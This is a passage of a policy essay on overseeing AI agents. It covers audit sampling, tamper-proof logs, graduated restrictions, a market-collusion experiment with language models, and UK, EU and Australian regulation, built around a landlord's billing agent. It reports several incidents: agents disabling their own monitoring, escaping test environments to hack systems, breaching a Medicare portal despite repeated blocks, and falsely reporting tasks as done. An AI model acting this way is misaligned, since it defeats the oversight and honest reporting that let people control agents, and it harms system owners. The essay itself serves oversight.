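The EU's AI Act will make some of these records compulsory for high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, such systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring by providers and deployers. *Article 19* on artificialintelligenceact.eu requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers. These duties will apply from December 2027 at the earliest.

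Article 12 of the EU AI Act leaves open most of what high-risk systems must log. It specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification systems, which identify people from a distance, for example by their faces. Their logs must record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which inputs produced a match, and who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, the Act does not expressly require logs to show which permission allowed an action.

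*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are not enough for high-risk work that people and AI do together, because many serious failures come from confusion over who delegated what or who was supposed to be checking, which these logs don't capture. The paper seems right about what an auditor needs. It is less certain that the Act requires it, since Surapani and colleagues point out that the Act prescribes outcomes such as traceability, not a particular design.

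The landlord's agent is probably not high-risk, so these duties wouldn't bind the landlord. Even if they did, six months of logs would cover only the latest 3,000 wrong charges. A landlord who discovered the fault after two years would need older billing records to repay everyone.

### How many actions to check

An auditor can often find a common fault by checking a small random sample. Suppose a fault occurs in a share *p* of actions. The chance that one randomly chosen action is free of it is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* of them are all free of it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one fault, the auditor needs that second chance to be 5%, so

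*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*).

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and ln(0.05) is about −3, so *n* is roughly 3/*p*.

The £4 error occurs in 2.5% of adjustments, so the auditor needs 119 checks, which cost £238 at £2 each. The number of checks barely depends on how many adjustments the agent makes, so a landlord with 200,000 adjustments a month would also need about 119.

This assumes that the auditor recognises every error they see. An auditor who notices only half of the errors would need 239 checks, because the rate of noticeable errors falls to 1.25%. One who notices 13.6% of them, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers blocked, would need 880. If the record contains only the charge and the £50 limit, the auditor can't recognise any of the errors, even by checking all 20,000 adjustments.

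The auditor also has to draw the sample at random from all the adjustments. An auditor who opens 119 charges from one building may learn nothing about a lease form that the landlord uses elsewhere.

If the auditor finds no errors in 119 checks, the true error rate is probably below 2.5%, but that still allows for almost 500 wrong charges a month. To be equally confident that the rate is below 0.1%, or 20 wrong charges a month, the auditor would need about 3,000 checks with no errors.

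A small sample also gives only a rough estimate of a problem's size. The auditor would typically find about three errors among the 119 sampled adjustments, which is consistent with a true rate from about 0.5% to 7%, or roughly 100 to 1,400 affected tenants. But once the auditor understands the fault, software can search all 20,000 adjustments for the same pattern and list the tenants to refund.

If the landlord stores the lease terms as machine-readable data, software could even recalculate every charge from them. The auditor would then use the random sample to check that data against the signed leases.

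### Checking serious actions more heavily

Random sampling is a poor way to find the one wrongful eviction notice. An auditor who draws 119 of about 20,000 actions has about a 0.6% chance of including it. For a 95% chance, the auditor would have to open about 19,000 records, which would cost about £38,000 at £2 each.

Sampling the notices separately is much cheaper. At £10 each, checking all 21 of the month's notices, including the wrongful one, costs £210. With the 119 adjustments, the audit costs £448. Checking five notices at random would cost £50 but would have only a 24% chance of including the wrongful one. If staff already approve every notice before the agent sends it, the audit can test whether they decided well.

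Financial auditors sometimes select transactions with probability proportional to their amount. This would serve tenants badly when an agent manages their housing, because a £50 adjustment would be over twelve times as likely to be selected as a £4 one, and an eviction notice, which has no amount, would never be selected. The auditor should instead sample more heavily the actions that could do someone more harm, and take an ordinary random sample of the rest.

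When auditors sample some types of action more heavily than others, they have to weight the faults they find to estimate the total. If an auditor checks every notice but only one adjustment in 168, each faulty adjustment in the sample represents about 168 in the full record, while each faulty notice represents only one.

### Keeping the sample unpredictable

Neither the agent nor the staff who run it should be able to predict which actions the auditor will check. One respondent in the survey by Chappidi and colleagues described people who changed large amounts of data to meet their performance targets, then changed it back after the audit.

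A predictable audit can fail even if the agent isn't deceptive. Suppose the auditor always checks the first 100 charges of the month, and the landlord's programmers fix whatever errors the auditor finds. The early charges will improve, but a fault that affects only later charges can continue indefinitely.

A landlord and an auditor could avoid this in three steps:

1. The landlord closes the month's record and sends the auditor its digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the contents that changes if anyone alters them.
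2. The auditor then selects actions with random numbers that the landlord and the agent have never seen.
3. The landlord hands over the selected records, and the auditor confirms that they belong to the record with that fingerprint.

### Checkers that share the agent's blind spots

Suppose the agent adds £4 because the lease database still lists a cleaning fee that ended last year. A second copy of the same model would probably confirm the charge, and so might another company's model that used the same database, or a person who read only the agent's summary, "cleaning fee due under the lease". To find this error, a checker has to consult a source the mistake has not affected, such as the signed lease and the letter that ended the fee.

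A second check can lose most of its benefit when both checkers tend to miss the same errors. If each checker misses 10% of errors, both will miss only 1% when their misses are unrelated, but up to 10% when they find the same errors difficult. Using a different model for the second check helps when the first model's reasoning is faulty, but if the evidence is wrong, the second check needs different evidence.

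A check can also be independent of the agent and still miss errors. A program that adds up each bill doesn't share the agent's reasoning, but it can't check whether the lease allows the fee. Shi and DiFranzo recommend that public documents explain who or what does the checking, which evidence it uses, how that evidence differs from the agent's, and what happens when the check fails. The last point matters because finding the £4 error achieves little if nobody has to stop the agent.

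### Keeping the record out of the agent's reach

The agent should not be able to edit or delete its own record, or switch off the software that keeps it. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that some of its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken their monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. The landlord can guard against this by having the billing system write the records under a credential the agent never holds.

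*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposes that an agent's deployer and the provider of a tool it uses both keep logs. If the billing company's log shows 20,000 changes by a landlord's agent and the landlord's log shows only 19,940, the auditor knows to ask about the other 60.

Surapani and colleagues describe ways to make tampering visible. One is to chain the records together, so that the fingerprint of each record, *F*, also depends on the one before it:

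*F*(*i*) = *H*(record *i*, *F*(*i* − 1)),

where *H* is the formula that produces the fingerprint. If someone changes record 500, its fingerprint no longer matches, and neither does any later one. A person who controls the entire log could recalculate them all, so the auditor should regularly store the latest fingerprint somewhere else. The chain also can't reveal an action that nobody recorded in the first place, but a comparison with the billing company's log can.

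### Outside auditors

A landlord's staff may be reluctant to report an error that earns the landlord money. An outside auditor has less reason to keep quiet, but one the landlord chooses and pays may still worry about losing the contract.

Some AI developers have begun to give outsiders internal access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. The company compared the arrangement to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. Unlike those examiners, who have legal powers, METR depends on Anthropic's agreement.

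OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study AI models. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI may remove confidential information and ask to delay publication. The scope could matter more than the redactions, since an assessor may not be able to report on something it was never allowed to examine.

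On 3 December 2026, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the first auditors may start work before they have a common standard to apply.

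These auditors examine developers, and their work could help many deployers, for example by finding that a model tends to exceed its permissions. They would not find the £4 error, because they have no access to the landlord's leases and bills. To find it, the landlord would need its own auditor, such as an accountancy firm. The firm would be more independent if it chose its own sample and reported to someone other than the managers who run the agent.

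### The privacy cost of complete records

Full logging creates a large collection of sensitive information. A complete record of what the landlord's agent does could include tenants' payment histories, emails about illness or debt, and every request from staff. Surapani and colleagues warn that such a log is an attractive target for thieves.

Employers can also use the records to watch their staff. In Chappidi and colleagues' survey of 100 respondents, 47 said their organisation used records to monitor or improve staff performance, and 23 said employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. Some described colleagues who had become depressed or less focused. But half of all respondents said record-keeping had changed their organisation for the better. The survey supports the worry about surveillance, but it does not show that organisations should keep fewer records overall. Resistance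 also harms the audit, because staff who distrust a log may enter information late or leave it out.

The usual reply is to limit what the record contains, who can see it and how long it lasts. Common principles of data protection law already require organisations to collect only the information they need for a stated purpose and to keep it only as long as they need it. The landlord could keep a short record of each charge for several years and the full evidence for six months, or longer if a dispute begins.

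Shi and DiFranzo propose separate views of the same record, linked by the action's identifier. A programmer would see errors and software versions without tenants' names. An auditor would see the permission, evidence and approvals for the selected actions. Tenants would see only the actions that concerned them. Random sampling also limits what the auditor sees, because the auditor opens only 119 of the 20,000 full records.

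Some ways of reducing the record would make the £4 error harder to find. Surapani and colleagues mention keeping full detail for high-risk actions and a summary for the rest, which saves storage. But small charges would count as low-risk, so the landlord would have the least evidence about the charges where the error occurs. Keeping just the lease clause and the balance for every charge would supply most of the missing evidence.

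Deleting personal data can also hide unfair treatment. Chappidi and colleagues describe a British police force's face recognition system that deleted images of people it did not recognise to protect their privacy. This made it harder to assess whether the system was fair. Similarly, if auditors can't see which tenants are elderly or disabled, they can't tell whether wrong charges fall mostly on those tenants. The landlord could let auditors make that comparison on the landlord's own systems and take away only the totals.

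## Graduated remedies when an agent does harm

Once an audit has found the £4 error, the landlord has to decide what the agent may still do while staff look for the cause, and a regulator may have to decide what to do about the landlord. A restriction on the agent, such as removing its access to a tool, keeps the software from repeating the fault. A sanction on the deployer, such as a fine, gives it a reason to take more care. Both can start mild and become more severe if the fault is serious or recurs.

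### Where graduated responses come from

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite set out the best-known version for regulators in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They drew it as a pyramid. At the base, where most cases should end, the regulator tries to persuade a firm to comply. If that fails, the regulator sends a warning, then imposes a civil penalty, then prosecutes, and at the top it suspends or revokes the firm's licence. When the firm starts to cooperate, the regulator returns to milder measures.

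Persuasion is cheap, and many firms will correct a fault when someone points it out. A regulator that punishes these firms straight away wastes money and may turn them against it. But some firms comply only under threat, and they will exploit a regulator that never goes beyond persuasion. Persuasion works better when firms know that severe penalties could follow.

Graduated remedies work only if the regulator can tell whether a firm has changed, deals with it more than once, and is willing to use the top penalty. If the only severe penalty is closing a bank that millions of people use, the regulator may never dare to impose it, and the bank will know that.

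In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had shared pastures, forests or irrigation water for generations without ruining them. These communities usually used graduated sanctions, in which people who broke a rule paid a small penalty at first and a larger one if the offence was serious or repeated. A small fine shows the offender that somebody noticed, and it reassures everyone else that they aren't the only ones obeying the rules. It also avoids driving out a neighbour who took too much water once, in a bad year. Users could also help change the rules, the monitors were users themselves or answered to them, and people had an inexpensive way to settle disputes.

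A landlord meets these conditions much better than the landlord's AI agent does. The landlord deals with the same regulators for years, remembers a fine and has a business to lose. The agent may not retain last week's warning, and it loses nothing when a tenant pays too much.

Graduated restrictions on an agent still make sense. When a deployer first learns of a fault, it doesn't know how far the fault extends, and stopping everything may hurt people who depend on the agent's work. A mild restriction can limit the damage while staff find out more. On this reasoning, the severity of a restriction should depend on how much harm the agent could still do, and much less on how many warnings it has had.

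### A ladder for an agent

A deployer could use five steps:

| Step | What moves the agent up to it | What evidence restores it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer sampling | A total or an audit suggests a fault that nobody has confirmed | About 300 randomly chosen actions without a fault | The manager who runs the agent |
| Human approval for one type of action | Staff confirm a fault in that type of action | A known cause, a fix, and correct results when staff rerun the old cases | Anyone on duty may impose it; a manager outside the team lifts it |
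| Loss of one permission | The fault returns after a fix, or a single repeat could do serious harm | A redesign, then a period of correct work under human approval | Anyone on duty may impose it; a senior manager lifts it after an auditor reports |
| Suspension of the whole agent | Faults appear in several types of action, nobody can explain them, or the agent interferes with its own records | A known cause, an independent test, and a gradual return through the lower steps | Anyone on duty may impose it; a senior manager and the auditor must agree to lift it |
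| Permanent withdrawal | Nobody can find the cause, or the agent does more harm than good even after repair | None; a replacement needs a new permission with low limits | The organisation's senior management |

Restricting an agent's permissions should be easier than restoring them, because a mistaken restoration may harm someone before anybody notices. A needless restriction causes some delay, but the deployer can usually lift it the next day. The people who decide on restoration should also have nothing to gain from the fault, which in the landlord's case rules out a rents manager whose bonus depends on income.

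By the 3/*p* rule, 300 random checks that find no errors suggest an error rate below 1%. For the landlord's agent, these checks would cost £600 at £2 each, and the agent could still make almost 200 wrong charges a month. Once staff know the cause, rerunning the 500 charges that went wrong is a much stronger test of the fix.

Evidence of this kind can't justify restoring every permission. Suppose an agent used to prepare 20 justified eviction notices a month and one wrongful one, and the landlord has since repaired it. After 62 correct notices in a row, or about three months' work, the landlord could be 95% confident only that the agent makes mistakes less often than before. Showing that fewer than one notice in 1,000 is wrong would take about 3,000 correct notices in a row, or more than 12 years. Human approval for eviction notices should be permanent, because the agent prepares too few of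 them to provide the evidence that would justify removing it.

### Containment levels in MI9

Wang, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *MI9*, describe a framework for supervising agents while they run, which they developed at the bank Barclays. It has four levels of containment:

1. The agent keeps working as before, but the software collects more information about it and a person approves high-risk decisions.
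2. The agent may finish its current task, but it may not make new plans or change its goals until a person has reviewed it.
3. The agent loses some of its tools, or gets versions that can read data but not change it.
4. The agent runs in isolation, where its tools return realistic but fake answers, so that staff can watch what it would do.

Complete shutdown is a last resort for critical violations that the four levels fail to contain. Wang and colleagues worry about the consequences of an abrupt stop. For example, a bank that shuts down a trading agent halfway through a series of trades may be left holding investments without the trades meant to offset their risk.

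Three monitors supply the evidence for moving an agent to a higher level. They check for actions outside its permissions, forbidden sequences of actions and changes in its usual behaviour. The bank sets the thresholds. In one example, a trading agent gets closer monitoring if it departs from its usual strategy by more than two standard deviations. It loses tools if it touches an investment it has no authority to trade, and goes into isolation if its position exceeds 150% of the limit. A serious first fault can therefore send an agent straight to isolation, the fourth level.

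MI9 also treats some agents more strictly than others for the same violation. Assessors score an agent from 0 to 3 on twelve criteria covering its autonomy, its ability to adapt and how much it carries over from one session to the next. They then divide the total by the maximum of 36 to get an index. If the landlord's agent scored 1 on every criterion, its index would be 0.33, in the second-lowest of four tiers. It would get fairly lenient treatment even though it can cause a tenant to lose their home, because the index measures how freely an agent works and not whom it could hurt. Wang and colleagues suggest that organisations also weigh the context, but their example scale rates a potential loss below $10,000 as low risk. The loss from a month of the £4 error would be well below that.

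In tests on 1,033 invented scenarios, MI9 detected 99.8% of violations, compared with 94% and 69% for two existing sets of monitoring tools, but it stopped only about 58% of attempted violations before they took effect. Language models wrote the scenarios and logs and calculated the scores, so the results may not carry over to real agents. The tests also didn't compare MI9's four levels of containment with an immediate shutdown, so they provide no evidence that the levels themselves reduce harm.

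### Governance graphs

Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) propose a governance graph in the theoretical one of two companion papers titled *Institutional AI*. The graph is a public list of the states an agent can be in and the evidence that moves it from one state to another. In their most detailed example, an agent can be active, warned, fined or suspended. Software outside the agent monitors it for violations, applies the penalties and records every change of state.

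The graph also allows a warned agent to return to active status through a voluntary compliance programme, a fined one by earning credits for good behaviour, and a suspended one through a formal procedure. Wang and colleagues say much less about how an agent regains access.

Pierucci and colleagues compare simple and complicated ladders of remedies. With two states, active and suspended, designers need to choose about three settings, and the rules are easy to understand. But a minor pricing anomaly leads to the same suspension as systematic market manipulation. This could make careful agents too timid, while an aggressive agent might decide that misbehaving is worth an occasional suspension. Four states, with ways to return to less restricted ones, allow a more proportionate response but need at least eighteen settings. Extra states help only if they separate kinds of behaviour that call for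 different responses.

MI9 and the governance graph differ most in what each step changes. MI9's third level blocks some of an agent's tools, whereas a fine under the governance graph takes only money. A fine wouldn't stop the landlord's agent from issuing another eviction notice, so the landlord needs a step that blocks tools, as in MI9. The governance graph is the better model for the published rules on restoration.

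### An experiment on collusion

The other *Institutional AI* paper, by Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), tested a governance graph in a simulated market. Two firms, each run by a language model, sold the same two products over many rounds. Each round, the firms decided how much of each product to make, and a product's price fell as their combined output of it rose. Each model's goal was to maximise its firm's profit.

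Firms in such a market can profit by dividing it, so that each makes mostly one product and faces little competition, and customers pay more. They can do this without an agreement because each can see what the other did in earlier rounds.

The researchers compared three conditions: no rules against collusion, a written ban in the models' instructions, and a governance graph. They used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in six pairings, three with the same model on both sides and three mixed. Each pairing ran 15 times under each condition, for a total of 90 runs per condition.

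Under the governance graph, an ordinary program without a language model checked for signs of market division. If a firm showed them, it first got a warning, which cost nothing. It then faced fines of 35%, 75% and 100% of the round's profit, with a minimum of $200. After the fines, it was suspended and could produce nothing. A firm earned a credit after two rounds of recovery and could use it to reduce its fine by one level.

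The researchers scored each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe collusion):

| | No rules | Written ban | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

Severe collusion fell from 45 runs to 5, and the average score fell in all six pairings. The written ban made little difference overall. When GPT-5 Mini ran both firms, the average score was higher with the ban (3.60) than without it (2.93).

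The program issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, with at least one penalty in 81 of the 90 runs. The threat of penalties alone therefore rarely kept the firms from showing signs of collusion, and much of the improvement probably came after the penalties began. Firms were suspended only 12 times. The software refused another 244 suspension requests because the signs of collusion had not lasted long enough.

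This is good evidence that enforced penalties can change what language models do when an instruction alone does not. But the fines came out of the profit the models were trying to maximise, so avoiding fines was part of their task. The program also looked for some of the same signs the researchers used to score collusion. The models may have learned partly to avoid those signs, a risk that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge. And each firm received a notice every round with its status and advice on how to recover, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the fines from that of the advice.

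### Whether sanctions can deter an AI

Kolt argues that AI agents do not by default value money or personal freedom, so it is unclear how a fine or prison sentence could deter them. If that is right, restricting an agent can only contain harm, by making the next harmful action impossible or slower. Any deterrent would have to target the people and organisations that deploy the agent.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues start from the opposite assumption, that an agent will respond to whatever changes its payoff. They express deterrence as a condition:

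*p* × *S* ≥ gain,

where *p* is the chance that the fault leads to a penalty, *S* is the cost of that penalty, and the gain is what the agent gets from breaking the rule. If collusion earns a firm an extra $100 and leads to a penalty a quarter of the time, the penalty has to cost at least $400. The agent doesn't need to accept the rule or feel any guilt.

Simpler learning programs show the same effect. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes an experiment by Chica and colleagues (2024) in which pricing programs, left alone, learned to collude by trial and error. When the researchers reduced a program's reward for charging more than the market average, collusion fell, and the largest penalties almost eliminated it.

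These results don't contradict Kolt, because the designers of both experiments had given the agents a quantity to maximise, and a penalty can deter an agent if it reduces that quantity. The landlord's agent has a list of charges to update and no profit of its own, so a fine would not affect its decisions.

The landlord could give the agent a score and deduct points for every overcharge that staff find. This might help if the agent were adding £4 because the rules rewarded it for raising income. It wouldn't help if the overcharge came from an outdated fee in the lease database, since deducting points doesn't correct the database. Deducting points only for the errors staff find would also give the agent a reason to make its errors harder to find. Kolt similarly warns that an agent designed to value its own freedom might resist attempts to shut it down.

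Deterrence also requires memory. The firms in the collusion experiment kept notes and saw the last 30 rounds, but many agents start each task afresh. Johnson (2026) addresses this problem in *Deliberative Curation*, which proposes rules for agents that maintain a shared store of knowledge. An agent may not remember a penalty from the previous round, so the system has to enforce it, for instance by limiting how much the agent can submit. Johnson expects the graduated penalties to deter agents that remember and operators who pay attention, and to contain the rest. For more severe penalties, the system also notifies the operator, who can pause the agent and repair it. Johnson's simulation never triggered the penalties, so nobody knows how well they would work.

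Johnson also distinguishes broken agents from hostile ones. Random errors suggest a malfunction, and the system quarantines the agent for a limited time without counting the errors against it, whereas a consistent bias suggests hostile intent. This test could mislead in the case of the £4 error, which always favours the landlord but could come from an outdated database entry. A deployer who only wants to contain the harm can act before determining intent.

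An agent's record is also easy to escape. Idowu and colleagues propose that a platform first limit an offending agent to low-value dealings, then exclude it for a fixed period, and finally bar it permanently. But they point out that a developer can change the agent slightly and relaunch it under a new name. The landlord could do the same by retiring the agent that overcharged tenants and starting a copy with a clean record. To prevent this, restrictions should apply to the deployer's permission for that type of action, so that they also cover any replacement agent from the start.

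### Choosing the first step for the landlord's agent

Graduated remedies can fail because the first step is too mild. Suppose the landlord moves the agent up one step for each wrongful eviction notice. Staff sample its work more closely after the first and require approval only after the second. If a wrongful notice costs a tenant £5,000 on average, waiting for the second imposes that loss on a tenant to save the landlord a half-hour review that costs £10.

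A gradual response made more sense in the collusion experiment, where another round of high prices cost customers some money but a later fine could still discourage the collusion. Pierucci and colleagues accept that some settings, such as content moderation, may need a rapid, all-or-nothing response because a gradual one would allow irreversible harm.

After the first wrongful notice, the landlord should therefore go straight to the third step and remove the agent's access to the notices system. Staff should also check notices already in the queue, because they may still go out after access is removed. If the landlord still wants help with notices after a redesign, the agent can draft them for a person to approve. It would then stay on the second step permanently.

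Too severe a response to the £4 error would also hurt tenants. Suppose half of the agent's 20,000 monthly adjustments are reductions, averaging £16 each. Suspending the agent for a month would prevent £2,000 of overcharges but delay £160,000 that the landlord owes tenants. Some of those tenants may be short of money, and a late reduction could cost them more than £4.

A narrower restriction avoids most of this. The landlord can require human approval for every addition of exactly £4 and let everything else continue. There are about 600 of these additions a month, including the 500 wrong ones. Reviewing them costs £2 each, or £1,200 a month, provided the reviewer can see the lease and the balance. The restriction is worth its cost if reviewers catch at least 60% of the errors, and the landlord would lift it once staff had found and fixed the cause.

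If the error came back after the fix, or appeared with other amounts, the landlord could take away the agent's permission to increase charges but still let it reduce them. Suspension would be reasonable if nobody could explain the errors or if the agent had altered its own records. The landlord should decide in advance which staff will take over during a suspension and which adjustments they will make first. Otherwise, managers may keep a faulty agent running because they can't do without it.

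Speed matters less for the £4 error than for the notices, because each day staff spend choosing a restriction costs tenants about £67 in total, which the landlord can repay. Deployers can compare other faults in the same way. The first remedy should be stricter the more harm the agent could do before the next decision and the less of that harm anyone could undo.

### How regulators treat deployers

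The landlord can restrict an agent in an afternoon but has little financial reason to look for an error that brings in £2,000 a month. Britain's four digital regulators said in a joint statement that an agent's autonomy does not reduce its deployer's responsibility. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026) reports that they also want businesses to work out who is responsible if something goes wrong and how consumers can put it right. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, said separately that autonomy is "not an excuse for poor compliance".

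So far, British regulators have mostly worked near the base of Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid, where regulators rely on persuasion. Meta launched its personal agent Muse in Britain in November and changed its consumer terms after discussions with the CMA, according to Legal 500's *Meta's Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026). Meta also agreed with the ICO to voluntary monitoring and reporting. The ICO has made enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta about agents that reportedly bypassed protections and gained access to outside systems.

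Persuasion has had some results. Ten large AI developers made or promised changes to their data protection practices after the ICO examined them. But regulators were already watching these companies, and they won't approach a landlord whose overcharging nobody has noticed.

Financial firms face more specific expectations, which the FCA published in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) on 24 November 2026. The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* explains that firms must be able to show how much autonomy their agents have, what risks the agents create, and which controls would work in real time and under stress. This applies whether a firm builds its agent or buys it. The FCA also pointed to its Consumer Duty, which requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm.

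Senior managers must take reasonable steps to understand the risks in their area and provide effective oversight. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms*, the FCA can publicly censure a firm, fine it, ban individuals from regulated work or prosecute. Holding managers personally responsible can deter harm because managers, unlike agents, value money and freedom. The FCA isn't asking for new powers over AI for now. Legal 500 reports that the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told a parliamentary committee in October that the regulator's priority was to make full use of its existing powers.

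### The European Commission and model providers

Many deployers build their agents on general-purpose AI models. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their access to the EU market, and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026).

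The Commission may soon use these powers over agents for the first time. On 4 December 2026 Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (The Next Web, 2026) says that some lawyers argue the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the Commission may be unable to impose penalties for some of the most serious incidents so far.

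Restricting a model's access to the market, like suspending the landlord's agent, could hurt people who did nothing wrong. Every deployer in the EU whose agent runs on the model might have to replace the model or stop the work. This makes the penalty powerful but hard to use, so a provider may doubt that the Commission would impose it on a widely used model.

### What it takes to deter the landlord

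These EU powers don't apply to a landlord who merely uses a model. In Britain, a large landlord with private tenants would probably come under consumer law, which the CMA applies to an agent's conduct as it does to a person's. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *CMA Focus On Agentic AI And Impact On Consumers* (2026) puts the maximum fine at 10% of global annual turnover. A landlord with a turnover of £50 million could therefore be fined up to £5 million.

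The condition for deterring an agent, *p* × *S* ≥ gain, applies to its deployer too. Over a year, the £4 error brings in £24,000. If there is a one-in-ten chance that someone finds it and takes action, and the landlord then only has to repay the money, the expected cost is £2,400, so ignoring the error is still profitable. To remove the profit, repayment and fines together would have to reach £240,000. That is well within the CMA's limit, but a regulator might hesitate to impose ten times the amount taken for what looks like a software mistake.

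A higher chance of discovery would allow a lower penalty. If half of such errors came to light, £48,000 would be enough.

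## How an affected person can challenge an agent's action

A landlord has more reason to look for faults if he expects tenants to complain about wrongful eviction notices, as they have good reason to do. Suppose a tenant has always paid her rent on time, but the agent reads a debt of £1,900 from the account of a neighbour with the same surname and sends her a notice giving her four weeks to leave. She didn't give the agent its permission to act, so she can't withdraw it and has to get somebody else to stop the eviction.

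### What the tenant needs

The eviction notice arrives in the landlord's name, so the tenant doesn't know that an agent made the decision. Knowing this would help her, because some legal rights apply only to automated decisions, and a mix-up between accounts is more likely if no person looked at hers. A short statement at the foot of the notice would be enough. It should explain that an automated system sent the notice, give a reference number, and name a person who can review it.

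The reference number should match the one in the action record. Otherwise, staff would have to search by surname, which may be how the mistake happened. The number should also be hard to guess, or a stranger could use it to ask about somebody else's eviction.

The tenant also needs one organisation that has to answer her. The landlord may blame the agent's supplier, which may in turn blame the landlord's data. British regulators hold the deployer, here the landlord, responsible either way, so it is simplest for the tenant to deal only with the landlord, who can recover the cost from the supplier if the supplier was at fault.

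If the landlord shows her the £1,900 balance and the account it came from, she can disprove the debt with a bank statement, without seeing the model's instructions or code. An explanation the agent writes afterwards would be a poor substitute for these records. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), 20 researchers probed a group of agents for two weeks, and the agents several times reported finishing tasks when the state of the system showed otherwise.

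Whoever reviews the tenant's complaint must be able to cancel the notice, and should also be able to stop anything that has followed from it, such as a solicitor's letter or a court claim. In 2019 some customers complained that Apple's credit card offered women less credit than men with similar finances, and one reported that no appeal had worked. New York's financial regulator later found no unlawful discrimination, but a customer with a valid complaint would still need an appeal that could change the decision.

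All of this has to happen before the landlord deletes the record. If the tenant complains after three weeks and the landlord takes eight weeks to reply, a log kept for 30 days will have been deleted almost seven weeks before the reply. Preserving the record when a complaint arrives would solve this, but only if she complains within the first month. With only 21 notices a month, the landlord could easily preserve the record of every notice from the start. In England she would normally have six years to sue for breach of contract, so keeping records for only six months could leave her without evidence for most of that time.

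Shi and DiFranzo found that public documents about agents rarely describe how an affected person can challenge an agent's action. In two incidents from the summer of 2026, people who had not granted the agent's permissions had to manage without a way to do so.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, even though the site had repeatedly blocked it. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the portal held totals for healthcare use and no individual medical histories or claims. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, but the agent did read some non-public files and left a small test file on the server.

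Emails that the government later gave to parliament show how slowly the news travelled. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives these dates, in Australian time:

- On 19 June the agent got into the portal. The government's own systems did not detect it.
- By 12 August OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach, after going back over billions of past test and training runs.
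- On 10 September OpenAI emailed an inbox that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public.
- On 11 September, almost 36 hours later, staff saw the email.
- On 15 September they confirmed that the portal had a weakness.
- Nine days after OpenAI's email, the prime minister's office finally heard about the breach.

OpenAI told journalists that it had spent the weeks between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Those weeks were only about a third of the delay before the email. A legal deadline that starts when a company discovers a breach could have shortened the delay by up to four weeks, but it would not have affected the nearly eight weeks in which neither OpenAI nor the government seems to have noticed the breach.

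Legal duties to report don't guarantee prompt reports. For 117 of 165 data breaches, Services Australia took at least 50 days after becoming aware of the breach to tell the privacy regulator, according to an audit described in iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*.

OpenAI had no clear legal duty to tell Australia about the Medicare breach. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to the Australian parliament in October that notification was at their discretion. Both said they would welcome a law requiring it. The government plans to introduce one next year, with a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to notify it quickly. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government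 is also considering a criminal offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models.

Once the government knew about the breach, its options were unclear. Ministers said in September that the breach raised questions about whether OpenAI had broken the law. By November the federal police had not opened an investigation, because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The government had its own cybersecurity agency, and its prime minister could complain directly to OpenAI's chief executive. A small business affected in the same way would have had much less chance of discovering the breach or getting an answer.

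### The software maintainer

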